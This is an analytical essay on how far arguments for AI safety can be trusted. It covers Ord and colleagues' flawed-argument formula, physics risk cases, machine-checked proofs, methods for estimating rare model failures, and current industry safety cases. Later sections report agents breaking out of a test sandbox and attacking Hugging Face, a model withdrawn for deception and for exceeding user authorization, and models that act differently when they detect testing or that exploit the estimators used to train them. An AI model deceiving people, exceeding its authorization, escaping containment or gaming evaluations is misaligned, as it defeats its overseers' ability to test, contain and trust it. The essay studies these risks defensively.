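In December 2017, Ali Rahimi accepted an award at the field's largest conference for work he had done with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. In his speech, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists had advanced metallurgy and glass-making, he said, but their theories were wrong, and he wanted something better for systems that affect health care and public debate. He asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that would explain why the field's methods work.

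Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, strongly disagreed, replying that engineers have usually built things before scientists understood them. His examples were the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane. He thought it was dangerous to criticize a whole field because its theory had not caught up with its practice. He recalled that researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than a decade, despite good results, because the theory was unsatisfactory.

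Much of what has happened since supports LeCun. Developers spent billions of dollars on the basis of scaling laws that nobody could derive, and the models improved roughly as expected. Measurements also revealed the role of weight decay in µP and showed that settings could transfer across depth, which theorists had argued was impossible.

Measurements can mislead when experimenters don't know what to hold fixed. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues measured which shapes of transformer use computation best. Many shapes did almost equally well, but the best was about 100 times as wide as it was deep, and many later language models copied this ratio. Dey and colleagues point out that such comparisons put deeper models at a disadvantage, because the best learning rate changes with depth under standard settings. When they repeated the study with CompleteP, the best ratios were below about 60 for models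 of up to 1.5 billion weights (excluding those that convert tokens to and from numbers), and even a ratio of 10 was close to the best. The original measurement was probably accurate for the models that Kaplan and colleagues trained, but recognizing that it was an unfair test of deep models required a theory of how the settings should change with depth.

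## How the chance of a flawed argument limits confidence

Developers can test a rule for setting the learning rate, but they usually can't test an argument that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Anyone who relies on such an argument has to consider how likely it is to be flawed.

### The flawed-argument formula

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk on condition that the calculation is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the statement that the argument is sound. Then

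P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an argument puts the risk at 10⁻⁹, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and would leave a risk of 1% if it were flawed. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁵.

This is 10,000 times the argument's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Refining the calculation to lower the 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁸ would barely change the total. Ord and colleagues use a milder example, with a one-in-a-thousand risk after a flaw, and still get about 10⁻⁶. The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks. If the argument's estimate were 10%, the total would be 9.99%.

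The formula also shows how a proof and a heuristic argument can support each other. In the earlier example of a network that fails only when three conditions hold together, the presumption of independence gave a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸, and a proof from the same facts gave an upper limit of 10⁻⁶. The proof holds whether or not the conditions are independent, so it limits the risk that remains if the heuristic argument is wrong. With a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody has missed a connection, the expected failure rate is at most about

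10⁻¹⁸ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁹.

At a billion uses a day, this is an average of up to one catastrophe a day. The average combines a 99.9% chance of practically no catastrophes with a 0.1% chance of up to a thousand a day, because any flaw would affect every use of the network. A single day without a catastrophe would nearly rule out the highest rates, but this test would be unacceptably risky if the first catastrophe were irreversible.

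### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues use retractions as a rough guide to the chance of a flaw. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 6 per 100,000. A statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions are for honest mistakes rather than misconduct. Journals retract only papers with serious and noticeable flaws, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

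Ord and colleagues also estimate how often people make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on the doses. Risk analysts have more time to check their work, but Ord and colleagues doubt that analysts are many orders of magnitude more reliable, and suggest a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake in each simple calculation. None of these figures comes from risk assessments of rare catastrophes, for which no such statistics exist.

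### Errors of theory, model and calculation

An argument can fail because its background theory is wrong, because its model leaves out something important about the case, or because somebody made a mistake in the calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, and his theory was at fault, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, when one program supplied imperial units and another expected metric ones. The chance that an argument is sound is therefore

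P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

A theory can be adequate without being exactly true. Newton's mechanics is good enough for many purposes but not for the electrons in an atom.

Arguments about neural networks can fail in the same ways:

| Error | Theorem | Effective theory | Heuristic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Treats safety as a property of single outputs when harm builds up over many | Starts from the lazy limit for a network that learns features | Uses a default rule that gives impossible answers, such as a negative average for a square |
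| Model | Assumes exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds | Keeps only the first correction in 1/width for a network that is too deep | Misses a connection, such as a common cause of several failures |
| Calculation | Contains an invalid step, or relies on a verifier with a bug | Gets a coefficient wrong | Makes a slip while combining the arguments |

A theorem stays true when its assumptions fail, as those of the descent lemma do at the edge of stability, but a safety claim that depends on those assumptions loses its support. Experiments can catch all three kinds of error in an effective theory, but only in the range experimenters can test. The most likely error in a heuristic estimate is a missing connection, which rechecking the arguments already supplied will not reveal.

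### Physicists' safety calculations

During the Second World War, Edward Teller worried that the heat of a fission bomb might start runaway fusion in the atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts how he took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the Manhattan Project's theoretical division. Their calculations reassured them, and the first bomb test went ahead in July 1945.

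A year later Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen nuclei would release with the energy that hot air loses as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they exaggerated the danger by assuming a reaction whenever two nuclei touched. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the temperature rose. The lowest ratio of losses to gains was about 1.6, according to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* It occurred at temperatures far above what the bombs then under consideration could produce.

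A margin of 1.6 is small, but the exaggerated assumptions make it safer than it looks. They protect against wrong numbers in the model, but much less against a process the model omits, and the three physicists acknowledged a distant possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way. They asked for further work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. A 1979 calculation at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory gave more confidence in the same conclusion.

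Eight years after that report, American physicists did omit a process when they predicted the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, even though they were experts in a hard science and knew the stakes. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers understood the relevant theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

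A similar worry arose before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven, when physicists considered whether it might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same. An influential 1999 analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, based on the fact that cosmic rays cause collisions throughout the universe without visibly destroying stars. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the stated risk.

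In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the report. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if planets were often destroyed, every observer would live on one that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for this by using a model of when planets form, and concluded that the risk was below 10⁻¹² per year. By then, RHIC had been running for five years on the basis of the flawed report.

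Ord and colleagues treat this as a warning, but the corrected limit was 2,000 times lower than the original, which shows that the conclusion of a flawed argument can still be right. The risk that remains when an argument is flawed is an average over all possible flaws, from misprints to fatal errors, and many of them do not increase the danger.

For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), Ord and colleagues worked backward from an acceptable level of risk. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths out of a population of 6.5 billion, the second term in the formula must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had yet provided a substantive argument for so low a figure.

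*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main analysis of black holes at the LHC, cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Such a figure is valid only if the physics behind it is correct. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but this does little to settle the dispute, because even a one-in-a-thousand risk would usually have caused no harm.

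We cannot use these cases to estimate how often safety arguments fail. Ord and colleagues chose some of them because something had gone wrong, and nobody has a list of all the comparable arguments that turned out to be sound.

### Objections to the formula

When an argument puts a risk at 10⁻⁹, doubt about the argument nearly always raises the estimate, because almost every other possible value is higher. Doubt about an argument that puts the risk at 50% could lower the estimate as easily as raise it.

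The choice of numbers is a more serious problem. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea how likely a disaster at the LHC would be if the safety report were flawed. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, an opponent who puts the chance of disaster given a flaw at 1% gets a total risk of 10⁻⁵, while a supporter who puts it at one in a million gets about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Ord and colleagues reply that rough numbers are enough to show when a report's own figure is untrustworthy, and that people can work out how low the unknown numbers would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that risk managers routinely use imprecise and contested probabilities based on expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice.

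These replies are reasonable, but they leave the formula more useful for rejecting a risk estimate than for replacing it. The formula can show that nobody should treat 10⁻¹⁸ as the risk of deploying a network. Estimating the actual risk requires evidence about what happens when the argument fails, which the proven limit of 10⁻⁶ provided in the example with three conditions.

Others worry that the argument would prohibit everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to cause a disaster, and the risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses a related objection, Pascal's mugging, in which somebody could block any project by claiming that it might cause a big enough disaster. It replies that the objection has little bearing on AI at present,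 because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

Very small probabilities can still be reliable under the formula. Lotteries depend on probabilities below one in a million, and organizers calculate these correctly because they designed the draw to be random and can test it repeatedly. A network's developers, by contrast, did not design its internal signals to be independent.

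Finally, the formula applies to *Probing the Improbable* itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that its reasoning is wrong and that people should take a report's 10⁻⁹ at face value. The other 10% still counts, and with Ord and colleagues' own figure of 10⁻⁶ the result is

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

or a hundred times the report's figure.

### What machine-checked proof changes

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If its small central checker works correctly and nobody has added a false axiom, an accepted proof contains no errors of deduction. Most of the recent AI-written proofs use the proof assistant Lean.

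OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model on 6 October 2026 (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the rest could contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a wrong sign (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) and revised 14 others.

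Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, which is within the range that Ord and colleagues took from biomedical journals. But the results had been public for only a day, so the final figure may well be higher. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs that Lean has not checked.

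Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Mathematicians ran into this limit with the proof OpenAI released in September for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

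The mismatch may be worse for OpenAI's result on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists, which is half of another famous problem. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description excludes unless the solver also proves further properties. If the post, which is openly hostile to OpenAI, is right, the public claim is wrong even if every line of the proof is valid.

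It is easiest to check that a formal statement matches the intended claim when the claim is short. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released about 17 million lines of Lean as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, without a readable explanation. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that two organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library still expressed confidence in the proof. They had checked that the code stated the right hypothesis and compiled, and independent proof checkers had confirmed the logic. People can trust such a proof without reading millions of lines, as long as they can read the statement it proves.

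A claim that an AI system is safe rarely has a short statement that everyone accepts. Guaranteed Safe AI would need such a statement and an adequate model of the world. Suppose an argument about a deployed system has a 0.1% chance of an error in its theory, 1% in its model and 1% in its calculations. The chance of at least one error is about 2.1%. Perfect machine checking would eliminate calculation errors, lowering the chance to about 1.1%. In pure mathematics, the same checking would remove nearly all the risk, because the claim is about the formal objects themselves.

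A proof assistant would help less with effective theory and heuristic argument. It could check the algebra behind the first correction in 1/width, but not whether that correction adequately describes a particular trained network. It could not certify the replica method, because the method is not a proof. ARC's heuristic estimator, if anyone builds one, would serve a similar purpose for heuristic arguments, but those arguments could still miss a connection.

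### When several arguments are better than one

Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can completely rule out its own failure. They propose adding further arguments, since a disaster is much less likely if all of them would have to fail. Suppose that each argument gives a risk of 10⁻⁹ and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, that one sound argument is enough, and that the risk is 1% if they all fail. If the flaws are independent, two arguments both fail in one case in a million, and three all fail in one case in a billion.

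Now suppose that all the arguments share one assumption, which has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being wrong. The chance that they all fail together is then at least one in ten thousand, and adding more arguments that rely on the same assumption cannot bring it below that.

| Number of arguments | Total risk, independent flaws | Total risk, shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |
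| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |

The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew are a real example of shared failure. The sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two took from that manuscript. Three papers with separate proofs would have been much less likely to fail together.

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano's analysis of black holes at the LHC is a better example of arguments that back each other up. They first argued that any black hole would evaporate almost at once, which several physical theories imply. In case those theories are wrong, they argued that a black hole that did not evaporate would probably keep its electric charge. Cosmic rays would then already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. In case that argument is also wrong, they showed that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would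 also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. The last argument depends on observed stars rather than on the theory of evaporation, so it could still hold if that theory is wrong.

The wartime arguments about the atmosphere were only partly independent. Bethe and Teller repeated Konopinski's calculation, but they probably used much the same model, so they guarded mainly against arithmetic errors. In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020, Bethe also argued that nuclear reactions must be less frequent around an exploding bomb than in stars, because the surrounding material is much cooler than the center of an ordinary star. This argument does not depend on the unknown reaction rate of nitrogen, but both arguments depend on a correct estimate of how hot the bomb makes its surroundings.

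Arguments can also share a source of error in the people who make them. Ord and colleagues warn that analysts who hope for a particular answer tend to build models that give it, so two teams with the same hope may make the same mistake without speaking to each other. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team try to estimate the risk objectively while another tries to show that it is real, and that each criticize the other's work.

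For trained networks, this is a reason to combine methods that fail for different reasons. An estimate from the weights can leave out a connection inside the network, while testing can miss a rare failure or use unrepresentative inputs. Ord and colleagues also recommend checking whether an argument correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. Lowering the thresholds in the three-condition example provides such a test, which could expose an error in the theory, the model or the calculation.

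In that example, however, all the methods rely on the same program to identify catastrophic outputs. If it misses a whole type of catastrophe, the proof, the heuristic estimate and the test results will all be too optimistic. More arguments about the network would not reduce the risk of this shared error, but an independent check of the program could.

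## Rare failures, chosen inputs and present safety cases

A hidden connection inside a network can ruin a failure estimate even when every measurement behind it is correct. In the three-condition example, the presumption of independence gave a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸. Suppose that one input in a hundred million has some unnoticed feature that triggers A, B and C together, and that the conditions are otherwise independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

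10⁻⁸ + (0.99 × 10⁻⁶)³ ≈ 10⁻⁸,

which is ten billion times the estimate. At a billion uses a day, this means ten catastrophes a day instead of one in 2.7 million years.

The hidden feature is the cause in only 1% of the cases where a given condition holds (10⁻⁸ out of 10⁻⁶). A tester who measures each condition's frequency correctly and multiplies the results will still get the wrong probability that the conditions hold together. More runs would not help, because the separate frequencies don't show how often the conditions coincide. The correlation between any two conditions is only 0.01, so someone estimating the probability from the weights might well drop it as negligible.

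The physicist's check from the same example would probably miss the feature too. At the lowered thresholds, the tester expects about a hundred triple coincidences in a hundred million runs. If the hidden feature is no more common at the lower thresholds, it adds about one coincidence, too few to stand out when the count varies by around ten by chance. The tester could find the feature by recording all three conditions together at the original thresholds, but that takes about a hundred million runs, as many as it takes to see one catastrophe.

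### Averages and tails

Most successful predictions in the theory of deep learning concern averages such as the test loss. If a language model's loss is 10 nats too high on one input in a million, the average loss rises by only 0.00001 nats. A theory could therefore predict the average loss correctly to three decimal places without accounting for these failures.

A theory that predicts the spread of a signal has a similar problem. Suppose a failure occurs when a Gaussian signal is more than six predicted standard deviations above its mean. The predicted probability of failure is about one in a billion. If the true spread is 10% larger than predicted, an error that hardly matters for typical inputs, the probability is about 25 in a billion. The signal may also not be Gaussian that far out. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, recalls that ARC's researchers tried to model the outputs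 of small language models as Gaussian and found that fitting the bulk of the distribution did not capture its tails.

### What a clean test record supports

Testing avoids these modelling errors, but it has a limit that is easy to derive. If a network fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence satisfies

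(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05.

For small p, the logarithm of the left side is about −Np, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The upper limit is therefore

p ≈ 3/N.

A thousand trials without a failure support an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, and a limit of one in a billion requires three billion such trials. The trials must also be independent, since a thousand rewordings of the same ten questions may provide little more evidence than ten trials.

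The limit applies only to the distribution of inputs that the tester used. If no input is more than k times as likely in deployment as in testing, the failure rate can be at most k times higher, and the limit becomes 3k/N. With a million trials without a failure and k = 100, that is three in ten thousand. But if people start sending a type of input that the tests never included, k is infinite and the test record gives no limit. An attacker who finds one input that always causes a failure can send it every time, however rare it was in the tests.

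Developers can make tests more like deployment. OpenAI recommends that evaluations match the inputs and length of real runs, and it built some of its tests from failures it had observed in long-running models. It found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in production. This approach helps most with kinds of failure that someone has already seen.

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until its inputs indicate that the year is 2032. A tester could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect other details that don't fit. Finding even one convincing input could be very hard.

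Hilton suggests describing a wide distribution of inputs instead. A tester who doesn't know who will be president in 2032 can randomize the name, along with other uncertain details, so that at least a few of the combinations are convincing. The chance of drawing one might be far too small for sampling to find it, but a method that works from the network's internals might still detect the danger without anyone knowing an input that triggers it. For example, it might find that three neurons each respond to one detail and that the network behaves harmfully if all three fire together.

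Someone still has to think of a distribution that includes the dangerous case. When an audience member asked Hilton why a failure rate on ordinary inputs should be evidence about adversarial ones, he replied that any kind of adversarial training has much the same difficulty.

### Estimating rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several ways of estimating such small probabilities on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight simple input distributions, in which each token is drawn independently. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely next one. They chose tokens for which this happens with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful. To estimate the true probabilities, they ran each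 model about 4.3 billion times per distribution. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in that many runs, so the smallest reference values are rough.

Two of their methods use importance sampling, which means drawing inputs from a distribution where the event is more common and correcting for the change. Suppose the event occurs only when two particular tokens appear, each with probability 1 in 10,000, so that its true probability is 10⁻⁸. If the tester raises both probabilities to 1 in 10, the event occurs once in a hundred runs. Each occurrence then counts as only

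(0.0001/0.1)² = 10⁻⁶

of an occurrence, which gives the correct average of 10⁻⁸. With 65,536 runs the tester would see about 655 occurrences and know the probability to within about 4%.

In practice nobody knows in advance which tokens contribute to the event. One method uses gradients to estimate each token's contribution, then samples the tokens that contribute more with higher probability. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs close to causing the event, so it can also exploit combinations of tokens.

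The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, do not need to find any input that causes the event. The better one records the model's last internal signal on each of a set of ordinary inputs and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 runs this gives about 4.3 billion artificial signals, and sorting makes it possible to count those that would produce the event without constructing them all. But uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, in which case the estimated rate would be wrong. The simpler method fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

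Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4 (lower is better). This suits safety, where underestimates are usually worse. The two importance sampling methods did best, followed by the recombination method. The Gaussian fit was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. The random walk did better on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there.

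These scores somewhat overstate how well all the methods work. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A developer worried about an event too rare to measure could fit such a formula only to more common events. Real inputs also don't consist of independent tokens, and a catastrophe would probably involve a long series of outputs.

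Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that causes the event. For instance, it is practically impossible to find an input that gives a particular output of a good cryptographic hash function, though the output's probability is easy to estimate. Cumulant propagation later gave good estimates of the probabilities of rare events in wide random networks without searching for inputs, but nobody has shown that it works on trained language models.

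### Forecasting from a small test

Another approach is to extrapolate from tests of a full-sized language model. Its outputs are partly random, so a query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They measure this probability for a small set of test queries and use the results to forecast its highest value in a much larger set.

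The method borrows from extreme value theory, which proves that the largest values in big samples tend to follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume one of these patterns, for which

−log Q(n) is proportional to n^(−k),

where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. They find k from the ten riskiest test queries. Suppose, for example, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third, and the formula shrinks it by another third for each further factor of ten. One query in 10,000 should then exceed about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 1.7%.

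For their main test, they generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 or more, and compared their method with a log-normal curve fitted to all the test queries. The errors below are geometric averages.

| Forecast | Fit to the ten riskiest queries | Log-normal fit to all queries |
|---|---|---|
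| Elicitation probability of the worst query | off by a factor of 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen risk level | 6–7 | 2,000–11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 20 | 300 |

The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so an average error of 50 implies that some of the other forecasts were very far off. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Fitting all the queries, most of which are harmless, gave a worse forecast than fitting only the riskiest ones, and a more dangerous one because it underestimated the risk more often.

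Most of these tests counted only one specific harmful answer or keyword, so calculating the probabilities takes little compute. In a smaller test that sampled full answers and searched each for a telltale keyword, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases when the worst query would succeed on more than half of its attempts. Jones and colleagues also varied a model's standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. For individual questions, forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average.

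This is a useful effective theory, but its approximation is uncontrolled because nobody knows how large a test set must be before the assumed pattern holds. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for query sets at most a thousand times larger than the test set. They expect the method to extend further, but forecasting from a thousand queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. They also assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, although real attackers adapt to the model.

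The method works only if some test queries come close to causing the failure. In the three-condition example, inputs without the hidden feature would not come close, and almost every set of a thousand inputs lacks the feature entirely. Testing on such a set would give no information about what happens when the feature appears.

### Training against an estimate

An estimate becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose or train a model. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, all with a true failure rate of one in a million, and an estimator that is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors are random, the lowest estimate will be around 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a developer who picks that model will think it is more than a thousand times safer than it is.

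Gradient descent can search much more thoroughly than this, and it can exploit an estimator's systematic errors. In the three-condition example, suppose the developer trains the network to lower the product of the three measured frequencies. Training might remove 90% of the ordinary triggers of each condition and leave the hidden feature unchanged. The estimate would fall from 10⁻¹⁸ to about 10⁻²¹, but the true rate would still be 10⁻⁸.

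ARC has described a training scheme in which one process searches for inputs that make the model produce catastrophic outputs, while another trains the model to produce fewer such outputs. A separate program would classify outputs as catastrophic or harmless. If the model becomes more capable than this program, the model may produce catastrophic outputs that the program classifies as harmless.

One ARC researcher accepts that the plan needs an estimator robust to this kind of pressure. He also describes a hoped-for tool that would detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. He says nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

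### What companies rely on now

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but AI companies have only recently begun to use them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that such safety cases can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

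According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not deployment. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks. They should also measure how often models recognize that they are being tested, and set limits on that rate beyond which work cannot proceed. They should use partly trained models to attack the sandbox (the closed environment in which a model runs) and find its weak points. A live monitor should alert a person and automatically pause a run before it does harm.

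In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, concludes that sandboxing alone is not enough. It says that OpenAI has introduced safety cases and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The company relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training because it cannot yet fully rely on the models' alignment to prevent harm.

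According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September because behavioural tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorized. Those faults were common enough to appear in testing, so the episode is good evidence that tests can catch frequent misbehaviour but little evidence about rare failures.

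Anthropic relies partly on comparison with earlier models. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), it reasons that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and reports no new concerning alignment properties. This is a sensible way to reuse earlier work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

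Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, sets out a fuller argument with three main claims:

- experience with earlier models and the incentives in training make dangerous misalignment unlikely
- the alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals
- the model could not have undermined that assessment.

Part of the evidence for the last claim is the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. This evidence weakens as models become more capable, so developers will have to replace it.

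The evidence in these documents comes mainly from tests, monitoring, containment and expert judgement. They cannot yet include a heuristic estimate of a large language model's catastrophe rate, because no method produces one at that scale. Effective theories such as µP help developers train models, but were not meant to show that the models are safe. Theorems provide the basic statistics of testing, and could perhaps be used more to verify the sandbox. Engineers design the sandbox and can keep it simple, so proving that it blocks certain connections is far easier than proving anything comparable about the model inside.

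The argument for using several layers of protection nevertheless already includes informal heuristic reasoning. Suppose three layers each miss one dangerous action in a hundred. If their failures are independent, one action in a million gets past all three. But if 1% of each layer's misses come from a single cause that defeats all three at once, about one in 10,000 gets through, a hundred times as many. OpenAI is right to use several layers, but the benefit depends on the same presumption of independence that failed in the three-condition example.

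### How unproven derivations could help

An unproven estimate can serve as a warning even if it is too weak to guarantee safety. Suppose 5% of candidate models have a dangerous rare behaviour, and a heuristic method flags 90% of those models and 10% of the others. If the method flags a model, the chance that the model has the behaviour rises from 5% to 32%, which is enough reason to delay its release and investigate. If the method doesn't flag it, the chance falls to about 0.6%, which is a worthwhile reduction but cannot support a claim of one in a billion.

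The method could add a lot to a safety case where tests are misleading, although the chance of a flawed argument would still limit confidence. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass every behavioural evaluation, and an estimate from its weights might be the only evidence that it behaves badly otherwise.

Derivations can also guide testing, which is less risky because the tests check the result. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide which of two language models should generate attacks on a fixed budget. They chose correctly 63% of the time overall, against 54% for always making the more common choice, and 79% of the time when the choice made more than a 100-fold difference. They also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment as a sign of how close a model is to failure.

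In the three-condition example, a tester can use the argument that the catastrophe requires A, B and C to decide where to look, even if the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ is wrong. One in a hundred of the inputs that trigger A has the hidden feature and also triggers B and C. A tester who collects 300 typical inputs that trigger A therefore has a 95% chance of seeing a catastrophe. Collecting them by random sampling would take 300 million runs, but a directed search or importance sampling might find them much faster. The search would have to cover the full variety of inputs that trigger A, because one that kept finding the same ordinary trigger would miss the hidden feature.
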